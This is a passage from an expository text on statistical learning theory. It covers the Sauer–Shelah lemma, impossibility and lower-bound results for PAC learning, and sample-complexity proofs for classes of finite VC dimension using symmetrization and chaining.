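Thresholds on three points illustrate the step. Their labellings are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Deleting the label of the largest point leaves A = {00, 10, 11}. Only 11 came from two labellings, 110 and 111, so B = {11}. The sizes of A and B add up to 3 + 1 = 4, the number of original labellings. The threshold class has VC dimension 1, and B has VC dimension 0.

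The bound Φ(d, m) is the smallest that holds for every class of VC dimension d, because the class of all sets of at most d real numbers has VC dimension d and produces exactly Φ(d, m) labellings of any m points. Thresholds, intervals and unions of s intervals also reach the bound. Half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, do not reach it, as the table for classes of that dimension shows.

| Points m | All labellings, 2^m | Φ(3, m) | Half-planes |
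|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 382 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 9,902 |

The growth function of half-planes is m² − m + 2, which grows like m² rather than m³. So classes with the same VC dimension can have quite different growth functions, and the lemma gives only the worst case.

### A polynomial or everything

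A simpler expression than Φ(d, m) is often more convenient. For m ≥ d ≥ 1,

Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d.

To derive it, multiply each term (m choose i) in Φ(d, m) by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1 because i ≤ d ≤ m. This gives

Φ(d, m) ≤ (m/d)^d × [sum over i from 0 to d of (m choose i)(d/m)^i].

By the binomial theorem, the sum in brackets is at most (1 + d/m)^m, which is at most e^d. For d = 3 and m = 100, the simpler bound (em/d)^d is about 744,000, or about 4.5 times Φ(3, 100). The difference matters little because sample bounds depend on the logarithm of the count. The logarithm of the simpler bound is d ln(em/d), which is 13.5 here, compared with 12.0 for Φ(3, 100) and 69.3 for all 2^100 labellings.

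If a class has infinite VC dimension, its growth function Π(m) therefore equals 2^m for every m. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, Π(m) equals 2^m up to m = d and then stays below a polynomial of degree d. No class has a growth function in between, such as 2^√m, which grows faster than every polynomial but more slowly than 2^m. If every set of some fixed size is missing at least one labelling, the class has polynomial growth. Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated this result with the cruder polynomial m^n + 1, where n is the smallest size at which Π(n) falls short of 2^n (so n = d + 1).

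The drop below 2^m can start slowly. If d = 50, the lemma still allows 54% of all labellings of 100 points, but fewer than one in 70 billion of the labellings of 200 points.

In the counting proof, the probability that a bad concept was consistent with all m examples was at most e^(−εm). A polynomial in m times this factor tends to zero as m grows, whatever the polynomial's degree, but 2^m times this factor grows without limit whenever ε is below ln 2, or about 0.69. So for small ε, a union bound over labellings can succeed only for classes whose number of labellings is bounded by a polynomial in m.

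The lemma also bounds the VC dimension of classes that are hard to analyse directly. Let C have VC dimension d ≥ 1, and let a new class consist of all unions of s concepts in C. On m points, each new labelling combines s old ones, so the new class produces at most (em/d)^(ds) labellings. It can shatter the points only if this number is at least 2^m. Blumer and colleagues conclude that the new class has VC dimension below 2ds log₂(3s), and they get the same bound for intersections. For unions of ten axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, where d = 4, the VC dimension is at most 392. The bound can be loose, as with unions of ten intervals, where it gives at most 196 but the true value is 20.

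### Where the lemma came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the result in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (1968). According to *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013), the note defines the growth function and gives the lemma as its first theorem, probably without proof for lack of space. It doesn't name the VC dimension, which Vapnik later called "capacity". The proof followed in their 1971 paper, which the journal had received in May 1969. The bound in that paper is weaker than the lemma because the sum runs up to d + 1 instead of d. For d = 3 and 100 points, it allows about 4.1 million labellings instead of 166,751.

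Norbert Sauer proved the sharp bound in a 1972 paper on families of sets, whose only stated motivation is a question from Paul Erdős. Sauer told Bottou that Erdős raised the question on a visit to Calgary and that the proof took a few weeks at most. Bottou thinks the 1968 announcement had probably reached Erdős's circle, but cannot establish this. Shelah needed results of this type for model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. In *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories* (1972), he states the sharp bound without proof as joint work with Micha Perles, and adds that Sauer proved it "later and independently".

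## Why can no learner succeed when the VC dimension is infinite?

Knowing the labels of some points in a shattered set tells a learner nothing about the others, so it can only guess on the points that are missing from its sample. If the class shatters a set much larger than the sample, most points are missing. The theorem below turns this into a precise statement, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* and Sutherland proves in a slightly different way:

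If C shatters a set of 2m points, then for every learner there are a distribution D and a target c in C such that, after m examples, the learner's hypothesis has error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A class of infinite VC dimension meets the condition for every m, and this makes it impossible to PAC learn.

### An average error of at least one quarter

Let S be a shattered set of 2m points, and let D be the uniform distribution on S, so each point of S has probability 1/(2m). For each of the 2^(2m) labellings of S, pick one concept in C that produces it, and let F be the set of these concepts. Choose the target uniformly at random from F. This is equivalent to labelling each point of S with an independent fair coin toss.

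The learner's m examples cover at most m points of S, so at least m remain unseen. For any unseen point x, the concepts in F form pairs whose members disagree on x and agree on every other point of S. Both members of a pair give the sample the same labels, so the learner outputs the same hypothesis for either target. This hypothesis labels x correctly for one member and incorrectly for the other. On average over F, the learner's hypothesis is therefore wrong on x exactly half the time, whatever method the learner uses.

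A fresh object from D is an unseen point with probability at least 1/2, and h errs on such a point half the time, averaged over the targets in F. The average error of h over these targets is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This bound holds for every list of m sample points, so it also holds on average over random samples. At least one target c in F must have an expected error of 1/4 or more, since the values being averaged cannot all be below their average.

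The proof shows that a bad target exists without identifying it. Sutherland notes that this technique, the *probabilistic method*, is often named after Paul Erdős.

### From the average to a probability

The PAC definition concerns the probability of a large error, so one more step is necessary. Let p be the probability that the learner's error on c exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in all others, so

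1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7.

With m = 100 draws from a shattered set of 200 points, the sample misses any given point with probability (1 − 1/200)^100, or about 0.61. On average, it contains about 79 distinct points and misses the other 121. A learner that reproduces the labels it has seen has an average error of about 0.30. The general bound of 1/4 is lower because it ignores repeated draws. Using 0.30 instead of 1/4 in the same calculation raises p from 1/7 to about 1/5.

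Even 1/5 is a large underestimate, because the calculation uses only the average error. The learner has not seen at least 100 of the 200 points, and its mistakes on those points are distributed like heads in fair coin tosses. An error of 1/8 or less allows at most 25 mistakes among the 200 points, and 100 tosses give 25 or fewer heads with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The learner's error on a random target is therefore almost certain to exceed 1/8, and there is some fixed target for which it is at least as likely to do so.

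A larger shattered set makes the task harder. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* replaces the 2m points with km points, which raises the lower bound on expected error from 1/4 to 1/2 − 1/(2k). With 100 examples and 1,000 points, the bound is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result for unrestricted targets, which is that for any learner and any fixed sample size, some distribution brings the learner's expected error arbitrarily close to that of random guessing.

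### Why no sample size is large enough

Suppose C has infinite VC dimension and some learner PAC learns it. Set ε and δ both to 1/8, and let m be the sample size the learner requires for these values. However large m is, it is finite, so C shatters some set of 2m points. By the theorem, for some distribution on that set and some target in C, the learner's error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The PAC requirement allows this with probability at most 1/8, so the learner does not PAC learn C.

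If the designer of the learner responds by asking for 20 million examples, the opponent can switch to a shattered set of 40 million points. The opponent can always do this because the definition requires the sample size to be fixed before the opponent chooses D. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the opponent has no shattered set larger than d points.

The hard distribution depends on the learner and on the sample size m. Sutherland points out that there need not be any single distribution on which a learner keeps failing however large the sample. On the class of all sets of positive integers, for example, the memorising learner from the first section eventually does well on any one distribution. But no learner can do well on all distributions with one sample size, because the class shatters every finite set of positive integers.

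### What the learner may know and do

The proof limits only the number of examples the learner sees, not its computing time or memory. It covers improper learners because the pairing argument uses only the label that h gives to x, so h can be any function. Blumer and colleagues accordingly state their version for every hypothesis space. The proof also covers randomized learners, because their internal coin tosses are independent of the labels of the unseen points. The argument therefore applies to each outcome of the tosses, and so to the average over all outcomes.

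The obstacle remains even if the learner knows the distribution D, the set S, the collection F, and that the target was chosen from F at random. It still doesn't know the outcomes of the coin tosses that determined the labels of the points outside its sample.

The theorem rules out every learning method, so it is stronger than the failure of uniform convergence, as *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a plan for formalising the theory, emphasises. Unreliable sample errors for some concepts in C could make ERM choose badly, but another method might still succeed.

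The proof also needs no measurability condition on C. On an infinite domain such as the plane, some sets have no well-defined probability, so a proof that learning succeeds has to ensure that the events it uses do have one. Here D puts all its probability on finitely many points, so every probability is a finite sum. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) traces the measurability problem to symmetrization, a step in the proof that finite VC dimension is enough for learning. Blumer and colleagues state their whole theorem for "well-behaved" classes, but their proof of the impossibility half never uses that assumption.

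### The no-free-lunch theorem

The class of all functions from X to {0, 1} shatters every finite subset of X. The impossibility result for this class is the *no-free-lunch theorem*. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it, for every learner and every sample size m below half the size of X, there is a distribution under which some function f has zero error but the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises this theorem in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

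The two results have the same proof and differ in what the opponent can choose. The opponent can use any 2m points if the target can be any function, but if the target must come from C, the opponent needs 2m points that C shatters, meaning that C produces every labelling of them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that needs only counting. If a learner knows the labels of m out of n points, exactly 2^(n−m) functions fit them, and at each remaining point half of these functions equal 1 and half equal 0. With 79 of 200 labels known, 2^121 functions still fit. So every learner that reproduces its sample has the same average error over all labellings, which is 0.30 for the 100 draws in the earlier example. Sutherland credits Wolpert (1996) with the general form of this result, which compares learners only on points outside the sample. Sutherland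 also relates it to David Hume's problem of induction, which can be illustrated by the fact that past sunrises do not logically imply that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Some people have drawn sweeping conclusions from this. Sutherland cites a website's claim that the result "calls the whole of science into question". Sutherland also repeats a story about a well-known theorist who declined to help some scientists because nothing the theorist did could help without knowledge of their field.

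For each learner and sample size, the theorem provides one bad distribution, but not every distribution is hard. If D is uniform on ten points, 100 examples include all ten with probability above 99.9%. A learner that memorises the labels then makes no mistakes, even if the class has infinite VC dimension.

A learner does not fail on every concept either. On the same 200 points, suppose the learner answers "no" on every point it has not seen. If the target labels only five points 1, the error is at most 2.5% for any sample. If the target labels all 200 points 1, the expected error is 61%. Only the average over all 2^200 targets is fixed. A target that is hard for one learner is also trivial for another. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a learner that considers only a single function f, and this learner is always right when f is the target.

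Sutherland finds a similar leap in an argument about computing time. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) proved that a learning problem is intractable, and concluded that AI engineers are extremely unlikely to produce anything like a human mind in the next few decades. According to Sutherland, the theorem shows only that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, every fast learning algorithm fails on some distributions. It does not establish that human-like behaviour is one of them.

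The no-free-lunch theorem applies even to learners that have a guarantee, such as ERM on the class of thresholds. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains why the theorem and the guarantee are compatible. ERM takes a class as input, and its guarantee compares the output with the best concept in that class. The theorem applies to ERM with a particular class, and for any class there are tasks on which all its concepts are poor. Suppose 200 points on a line have random labels. Thresholds produce 201 labellings of these points, and a union bound with Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 95%, every threshold is wrong on at least 35% of the points. ERM still finds a threshold close to the best one, but even the best one has high error.

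So a learner needs a class that suits the task to do well, and VC dimension does not help to choose that class. Sutherland observes that flipping every concept's labels on the same set of points leaves the VC dimension of the class unchanged. Thresholds flipped on an arbitrary set of numbers still have VC dimension 1, although few people would call them simple.

### Lower bounds for a finite VC dimension

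The same method bounds the sample size from below when the VC dimension is a finite number d. Blumer and colleagues use the uniform distribution on a shattered set of d points. After m examples, at least d − m points are unseen, so some concept has an expected error of at least (d − m)/(2d). A learner that meets the PAC requirement has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and error at most 1 otherwise, so its expected error is at most ε(1 − δ) + δ. The two statements are compatible only if

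m ≥ d (1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)).

For d = 101 and ε = δ = 0.01, the learner needs at least 97 examples. The bound never exceeds d, however small ε is, because a learner that has seen all d points makes no mistakes.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, removed this limitation with a different distribution. They put most of the probability on one point whose label reveals nothing, so that informative examples are rare. Their theorem is:

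If d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

Take a shattered set of d points, and call one of them the common point and the other n = d − 1 the rare points. Give the common point probability 1 − 8ε and each rare point probability 8ε/n. Consider the 2^n targets that label the common point 1, one for each labeling of the rare points. We can assume the learner labels the common point correctly, since all the targets agree on it. Call a sample *poor* if it contains at most half of the rare points.

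After a poor sample, at least n/2 rare points are unseen. The learner is wrong on half of them on average, which is at least n/4 mistakes. Each mistake adds 8ε/n to the error, so the average error is at least 2ε. As before, for some single target, the learner's expected error over the poor samples is at least 2ε.

The error is at most 8ε, the total probability of the rare points. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds ε after a poor sample. The expected error after such a sample is at least 2ε, so 2ε ≤ 8εp + ε(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/7.

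Let m = n/(32ε). The expected number of draws that land on rare points is 8εm = n/4. A sample that is not poor has more than n/2 such draws, which is over twice the expected number. By a standard bound for repeated independent trials, the probability of this is at most e^(−n/12), which is at most e^(−1/12), or about 0.92. So the sample is poor with probability greater than 0.07.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance above 0.07 × 1/7 = 0.01 that the error exceeds ε. Since δ is at most 0.01, the learner fails the PAC requirement. Poor samples are even more likely with fewer examples, so the learner also fails for smaller values of m.

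For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the common point has probability 0.92 and each of the 100 rare points has probability 0.0008. The bound is 100/0.32 = 312.5, so the learner needs at least 313 examples. With 312, about 25 are expected to land on rare points. More than three quarters of the rare points then typically stay unseen, and the average error is about 3%, three times the allowed error ε.

The constant 32 is therefore far from the best possible, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues say that they made no serious attempt to optimise it. They mention a variant in which the *expected* error is at least ε for some target whenever m is below (d − 1)/(2eε), where e ≈ 2.718. This follows roughly from giving each rare point probability 1/m, since each then stays unseen with probability about 1/e and the average error is about n/(2em). For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the expected error is at least 1% for any sample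 size up to about 1,839. Sutherland states the original bound in terms of error, saying that for every m above d/2, some target in C and some distribution give the learner an error above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1%.

### The price of confidence

As δ shrinks towards zero, all of these bounds stay below a fixed limit, but the number of examples that a learner needs grows without limit. Blumer and colleagues prove this with only two points. Let two concepts in C agree on a point a and disagree on a point b, and give b a probability just above ε and a the rest. With probability about (1 − ε)^m, the sample consists entirely of copies of a. The learner then cannot tell which of the two concepts is the target, and its label for b is wrong for one of them. The resulting error is above ε, so the learner fails if (1 − ε)^m is greater than δ. It therefore needs at least

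((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ)

examples, for any ε below 1/2. A learner that tosses a coin for b fails half as often on the worse of the two targets, which replaces δ by 2δ in this bound.

The argument applies to every class except those that Blumer and colleagues call trivial. A trivial class contains either one concept or two concepts that disagree on every input, so one example is enough to identify the target concept.

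For d = 101 and δ = 0.01, the three bounds are:

| ε | Uniform distribution on d points | One common point, d − 1 rare ones | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 | 32 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 313 | 456 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 3,125 | 4,601 |

In this example, the two-point bound is the largest for small ε because ln(1/δ) is 4.6 and (d − 1)/32 is 3.1. For d = 1,001 and ε = 0.01, the bound from rare points is 3,125, while the two-point bound stays at 456.

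A learner has to satisfy all these bounds, so the sample complexity is at least of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. This is still the standard lower bound, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) quotes it in that form.

The bound can show that a known algorithm uses nearly as few examples as possible. For ANDs of clauses, each an OR of at most k conditions on n bits, counting hypotheses gave a sample size of order (n^k + ln(1/δ))/ε. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that the VC dimension is also of order n^k, so no learner can improve on this sample size by more than a constant factor. The class shatters the set of all strings with exactly k zeros. For any labeling of these strings, the formula has one clause for each string labeled 0, requiring at least one of the k bits that are off in that string to be on. The string violates that clause, and every other string in the set satisfies it.

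The constants can still differ greatly. For n = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 such strings. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound from the uniform distribution is 32 examples, while the bound from counting is 2,803.

### Learners that ask questions

The pairing argument assumes that the learner cannot find out the label of an unseen point. In Valiant's original model, the learner can ask for the label of any object, although it sees only positive examples and must avoid false positives. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2026 that a lower bound linear in the VC dimension d still holds in this model. If ε and δ are below 1/2 and the learner may use up to M examples and M questions, then M ≥ (d − 1)/9.

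The proof counts the targets on which the learner can succeed. Suppose C shatters a set of 9M + 2 points. Choose 4M + 1 of them at random as the positive points, and let D be uniform on those. M examples reveal at most M positive points, and the M answers can form at most 2^M sequences. For each sequence the learner outputs one hypothesis, which must lie inside the hidden set and cover more than half of it. Only a limited number of hidden sets can contain any such hypothesis.

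When M = 1, five of 11 points are positive, and the learner sees one of them and asks one question. There are 210 ways to choose the other four positive points. A successful hypothesis contains at least three of the five, and at most 28 of these choices make a given three points all positive. The question has two possible answers, so the learner can succeed for at most 56 of the 210 choices, or 27%. Hanneke and colleagues show that this share is at most one half for every M, so the learner fails with probability at least 1/2 on average, and with at least that probability for some target.

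The same bound holds on infinite domains, so a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable in Valiant's model either. Finite VC dimension does not guarantee learnability in that model. The class containing the whole domain and every set that omits one point has VC dimension 1, but it is the first section's example of a class that is unlearnable there.

Hanneke and colleagues add that, by a 1993 theorem of Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, a class of infinite VC dimension cannot be learned even if the learner knows D exactly and may ask any yes/no question about the target, such as whether it contains more than half of the shattered points. To see why, suppose D is uniform on n shattered points. The answers to q questions lead to at most 2^q different hypotheses, and each hypothesis has error at most 1/8 for no more than about 2^(0.55n) of the 2^n labellings. A deterministic learner therefore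 needs at least 0.45n questions to succeed on every labelling. Since a class of infinite VC dimension shatters arbitrarily large sets, no fixed number of questions is enough for such a learner.

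## Why is finite VC dimension enough for learning?

If the VC dimension d is finite, every consistent learner succeeds once its sample is large enough. Blumer and colleagues proved this in the following form:

If C has finite VC dimension d ≥ 1, and a consistent learner receives

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples, then for every target in C and every distribution D it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a concept with error at most ε.

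The theorem assumes that C satisfies a measurability condition, which holds for practically every class in use. A consistent learner always exists, because a learner can go through the concepts in some fixed order and output the first one that fits the sample. This procedure may not be computable.

### Why the learner's own sample is not enough

In the counting proof, the learner can fail only if some bad concept, one with error above ε, fits the sample. Π(m) cannot simply replace |C| in that proof, even though C produces at most Π(m) labellings on m points, because all the concepts that fit the sample give it the same labelling as the target, whatever their errors. For example, suppose D is uniform between 0 and 1, the target's cut-off is 0.5, and the sample consists of the points 0.2 and 0.9. Thresholds at 0.51 and 0.89 both fit the sample, but the first has error 0.01 and the second 0.39.

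Whether a hypothesis is bad depends on D, so the proof has to replace badness with a condition on finitely many points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis did this in 1971 by using a second sample, a technique now called *symmetrization*. The 1989 proof follows theirs, with changes that take advantage of the realizable case.

### Step 1: a second sample replaces the distribution

Fix a target c and a distribution D, and let S be the learner's sample of m examples. Imagine another m examples T, drawn independently from the same D. Nobody has to collect T, which exists only in the proof. A bad concept that survives S gets each example in T wrong with probability above ε, so on average it makes more than εm mistakes there. Call the pair (S, T) *revealing* if some concept in C makes no mistakes on S and at least εm/2 mistakes on T. Then, for m ≥ 2/ε,

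Pr[some bad concept survives S] ≤ 2 Pr[(S, T) is revealing].

Suppose that at least one bad concept survives S, and let h be one of them. The choice of h depends only on S, so T is independent of h. If h has error p > ε, its number of mistakes on T has mean pm and variance at most pm. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies t or more from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by t². With t = pm/2, the chance of fewer than pm/2 mistakes is at most 4/(pm), which is below 1/2 once m ≥ 8/ε. Blumer and colleagues check the remaining sizes, from 2/ε to 8/ε, with the exact binomial formula. So whenever a bad concept survives S, the pair is revealing with probability at least 1/2, which accounts for the factor 2.

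The right-hand side no longer involves the true error of any concept. Whether a pair is revealing depends only on how the concepts in C label its 2m points.

### Step 2: only Π(2m) labellings remain

Suppose the 2m points are fixed but not yet divided into S and T. The concepts in C label these points in at most Π(2m) ways. Each labelling has one *mistake pattern*, the set of points where it differs from the target's labelling, so there are at most Π(2m) mistake patterns.

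This step avoids counting thresholds separately when they make the same mistakes on the sample, which made the earlier bound too loose. On 200 points, a million thresholds have at most 201 distinct mistake patterns, and so does the class of all real thresholds.

### Step 3: shuffle the points between the halves

The 2m points are independent draws from one distribution, so every order is equally likely. We can therefore draw all 2m points first and then choose at random which m of them form S.

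A mistake pattern with k marks can make the pair revealing only if k is at least εm/2 and all k marked points land in T. The first marked point lands in T with probability m/(2m) = 1/2. If it does, the second lands there with probability (m − 1)/(2m − 1). If both do, the third lands there with probability (m − 2)/(2m − 2), and so on. None of these factors exceeds 1/2, so the pattern makes the pair revealing with probability at most 2^(−k), which is at most 2^(−εm/2). For m = 100 and ε = 0.1, a pattern needs at least five marks among the 200 points. The chance that five marked points all land in T is 2.97%, just under the bound of 2^(−5), or 3.13%.

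The union bound over at most Π(2m) patterns shows that the pair is revealing with probability at most Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2). This holds for every choice of the 2m points, so it also holds on average over them. Together with the factor 2 from the first step,

Pr[some bad concept survives S] ≤ 2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

For m below 2/ε the right-hand side is above 1, so the inequality is true for every m.

The proof has the same shape as the counting proof, with a different object in each line:

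| | Finite class | Finite VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The union bound runs over | concepts in C | labellings of 2m points |
| Number of terms | at most \|C\| | at most Π(2m) |
| The chance comes from | drawing m examples from D | splitting 2m fixed points in half |
| One term is at most | e^(−εm) | 2^(−εm/2) |
| Cost of the second sample | none | a factor of 2 |
| Failure probability | \|C\| e^(−εm) | 2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2) |

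The proof can use Π(2m) in place of |C| because it fixes the points before choosing the random split. The list of labellings depends on the points, so once they are fixed, the list is fixed too and only the split is random.

The three steps do not use the assumption that c belongs to C. If c lies outside C, the same bound applies to the error of every concept in C that fits the sample, although C may contain no such concept.

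The *error region* of a concept is the set of objects on which it disagrees with the target. The theorem's proof shows that a large random sample very probably contains a point from every error region of probability above ε. Blumer and colleagues call such a set of points an *ε-transversal*. Under the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, points spaced ε apart form an ε-transversal for all closed intervals. The open sets, a class of infinite VC dimension, have no finite ε-transversal for any ε below 1, because removing finitely many points from the interval leaves an open set of probability 1.

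### A polynomial against an exponential

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2m) ≤ (2em/d)^d, a polynomial in m, while 2^(−εm/2) shrinks exponentially. For half-planes the growth function is known exactly, and with ε = 0.1 the two factors develop as follows:

| m | Labellings of 2m points | Chance that one misleads | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39,802 | 1 in 32 | 2,488 |
| 300 | 359,402 | 1 in 32,768 | 22 |
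| 500 | 999,002 | 1 in 34 million | 0.06 |
| 700 | 1,958,602 | 1 in 34 billion | 0.0001 |

From 500 to 700 examples, the number of labellings roughly doubles, while the chance that a given labelling is misleading falls by a factor of 1,024. The bound is therefore useless for small samples but soon becomes tiny as the sample grows. If the VC dimension is infinite, Π(2m) is 2^(2m) and the bound is at least 2^(1.5m) for every ε, so it grows with more data.

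To get a formula for the sample size, we need 2 (2em/d)^d 2^(−εm/2) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into

εm/2 ≥ d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ).

It is enough if half of the left-hand side, εm/4, covers each term on the right. For the confidence term this means m ≥ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), the first number in the theorem. For the other term it means

m ≥ (4d/ε) log₂(2em/d),

which has m on both sides. Blumer and colleagues try m = (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). The left-hand side is then (4d/ε) log₂(169/ε²), and the right-hand side is (4d/ε) log₂((16e/ε) log₂(13/ε)). So the inequality holds if 169/ε² is at least (16e/ε) log₂(13/ε), which simplifies to

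3.88/ε ≥ log₂(13/ε).

At ε = 1 the left side is 3.88 and the right side is 3.70, and as ε shrinks the left side grows much faster. Any larger m also works, because m grows faster than its logarithm.

For half-planes, with d = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first number in the theorem is 213 and the second is 240 × log₂ 130, or about 1,690. The larger of the two is enough, so the same 1,690 examples work for every δ down to about 4 × 10^(−13). For rectangles, where d = 4, the formula gives about 2,250, although 176 examples were enough for the learner that outputs the tightest rectangle.

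A good part of this gap comes from the algebra. Solving the inequality 2 (2em/d)^d 2^(−εm/2) ≤ δ numerically, instead of using the formula, more than halves the larger numbers:

| Class | d | Formula | Solved numerically | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 562 | 322 | 37 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 1,686 | 729 | none given |
| Rectangles | 4 | 2,248 | 931 | 176 |

For half-planes, using the exact growth function reduces the number of examples further, to 506. A version of the proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* bounds the chance that one labelling misleads by e^(−εm/4), which is weaker than 2^(−εm/2), and its formula gives 3,212 examples for half-planes.

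The rest of the gap has two sources. The general proof is wasteful, because it requires only half of the expected mistakes to appear in T and adds the risks of labellings that overlap. The general theorem also covers more cases than the direct argument for rectangles, which applies to one learner, whose output always lies inside the target. The theorem also applies to a learner that outputs the largest rectangle it can fit between the negative examples, and to every other class of VC dimension 4. So 2,250 examples are certain to be enough, but that number is a poor guide to how many a particular learner needs. The form of the bound is more informative than its constants. The bound grows in proportion to d and, apart from a logarithm that some improper learners can avoid, in proportion to 1/ε.

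The guarantee holds for every consistent learner, so the number of examples that is enough does not depend on how the learner searches for a hypothesis. Blumer and colleagues apply it to the perceptron, which cycles through the examples and adjusts a half-space until it makes no mistakes. Half-spaces in ten dimensions have VC dimension 11, so 6,180 examples are enough at the usual ε and δ. The same number is enough for linear programming or any other method that finds a separating half-space.

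### When no concept fits the data

For finite classes, the agnostic bound rested on uniform convergence. In general, C has *uniform convergence* if there is a finite sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D over labelled objects, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|sample error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε for all h in C.

The bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis from 1971 covers exactly this. In the notation used here, for m ≥ 2/ε²,

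Pr[some concept's sample error is off by more than ε] ≤ 4 Π(2m) e^(−ε²m/8).

The proof uses the same three steps. If some concept's error on S differs from its true error by more than ε, then with probability at least 1/2 its error on T is within ε/2 of its true error, again by Chebyshev's inequality. In that case, its errors on S and T differ by at least ε/2. Once the 2m labelled points in S and T are fixed, there are again at most Π(2m) mistake patterns, since each labelling of the points by a concept gives one pattern when compared with the given labels.

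The shuffle pairs each example in S with one in T and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. For a fixed pattern, the difference between the errors on the two halves is then an average of m independent terms, each between −1 and 1 with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality for terms in this range, the probability of a difference of ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−ε²m/8). The union bound multiplies this by Π(2m), and the first step multiplies it by 2.

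Vapnik and Chervonenkis point out that Glivenko's theorem on estimating a distribution from data is a special case. For thresholds, Π(m) = m + 1, so the bound tends to zero, and the share of the sample below a cut-off converges to the true probability for all cut-offs at once. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) accordingly calls a class with uniform convergence a *uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class*.

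ERM comes within ε of the best concept if all sample errors are within ε/2 of the true errors, as in the argument for finite classes. The condition on m becomes 4 Π(2m) e^(−ε²m/32) ≤ δ. For half-planes with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using Π(2m) ≤ (2em/d)^d, this condition requires about 133,000 examples, compared with 729 in the realizable case. Squaring ε accounts for a factor of ten in the increase, the larger constants for about eleven, and the larger logarithm for the rest.

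A learner needs far fewer than 133,000 examples if it finds a concept that makes few mistakes on them. Blumer and colleagues use a result of Vapnik's to show that the probability that some concept has true error above ε, but sample error at most half its true error, is below 8 Π(2m) e^(−εm/16). The exponent contains ε rather than ε², so fewer examples are enough. If a learner finds a half-plane that is wrong on at most 5% of 5,205 examples, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most 10%, wherever the labels come from.

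### Removing a logarithm by chaining

The 1971 bound gives a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² for agnostic learning. The factor ln(1/ε) comes from the way the union bound treats labellings. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, credit its removal mainly to work by Michel Talagrand in 1994, which used a technique called *chaining*. The result is that ERM is an agnostic learner with a sample size of order

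(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The coin tosses of the shuffle are random signs σ₁, …, σₘ, each +1 or −1. A mistake pattern on m points is a vector a of zeros and ones, and its contribution to the difference between the halves is the sum of the σᵢaᵢ, divided by m. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) writes out the standard estimate for such sums. Among N vectors of length at most r, the expected largest sum is at most r√(2 ln N). A vector of m zeros and ones has length at most √m, and N is at most (em/d)^d. Treating all patterns alike therefore gives a largest difference of about

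√(2d ln(em/d)/m),

and the logarithm inside the root becomes the extra factor in the sample size.

This estimate ignores that many patterns are nearly the same. Two patterns that differ on 1% of the points have sums that differ very little, so the chance that either sum is large is about the same as the chance for one alone. Chaining uses this at every scale. For k = 0, 1, 2, … it takes a finite set Vₖ of patterns such that every pattern agrees with some member of Vₖ on all but a fraction 4^(−k) of the points. Each pattern is then the end of a chain that starts from a single pattern in V₀ and moves through closer and closer approximations in V₁, V₂, ….

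A step from Vₖ₋₁ to Vₖ is a vector of length at most 3√m × 2^(−k), because both ends are close to the same pattern. The estimates in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) give at most e^(16dk) possible steps at level k. By the estimate for finite sets of vectors, level k then adds at most a constant times √(dm) × √k × 2^(−k) to the largest sum. The numbers √k × 2^(−k) add up to at most about 1.35, however many levels there are. The largest sum is therefore at most a constant times √(dm), and dividing by m leaves a constant times √(d/m), with no logarithm. Setting this equal to ε gives a sample size of order d/ε².

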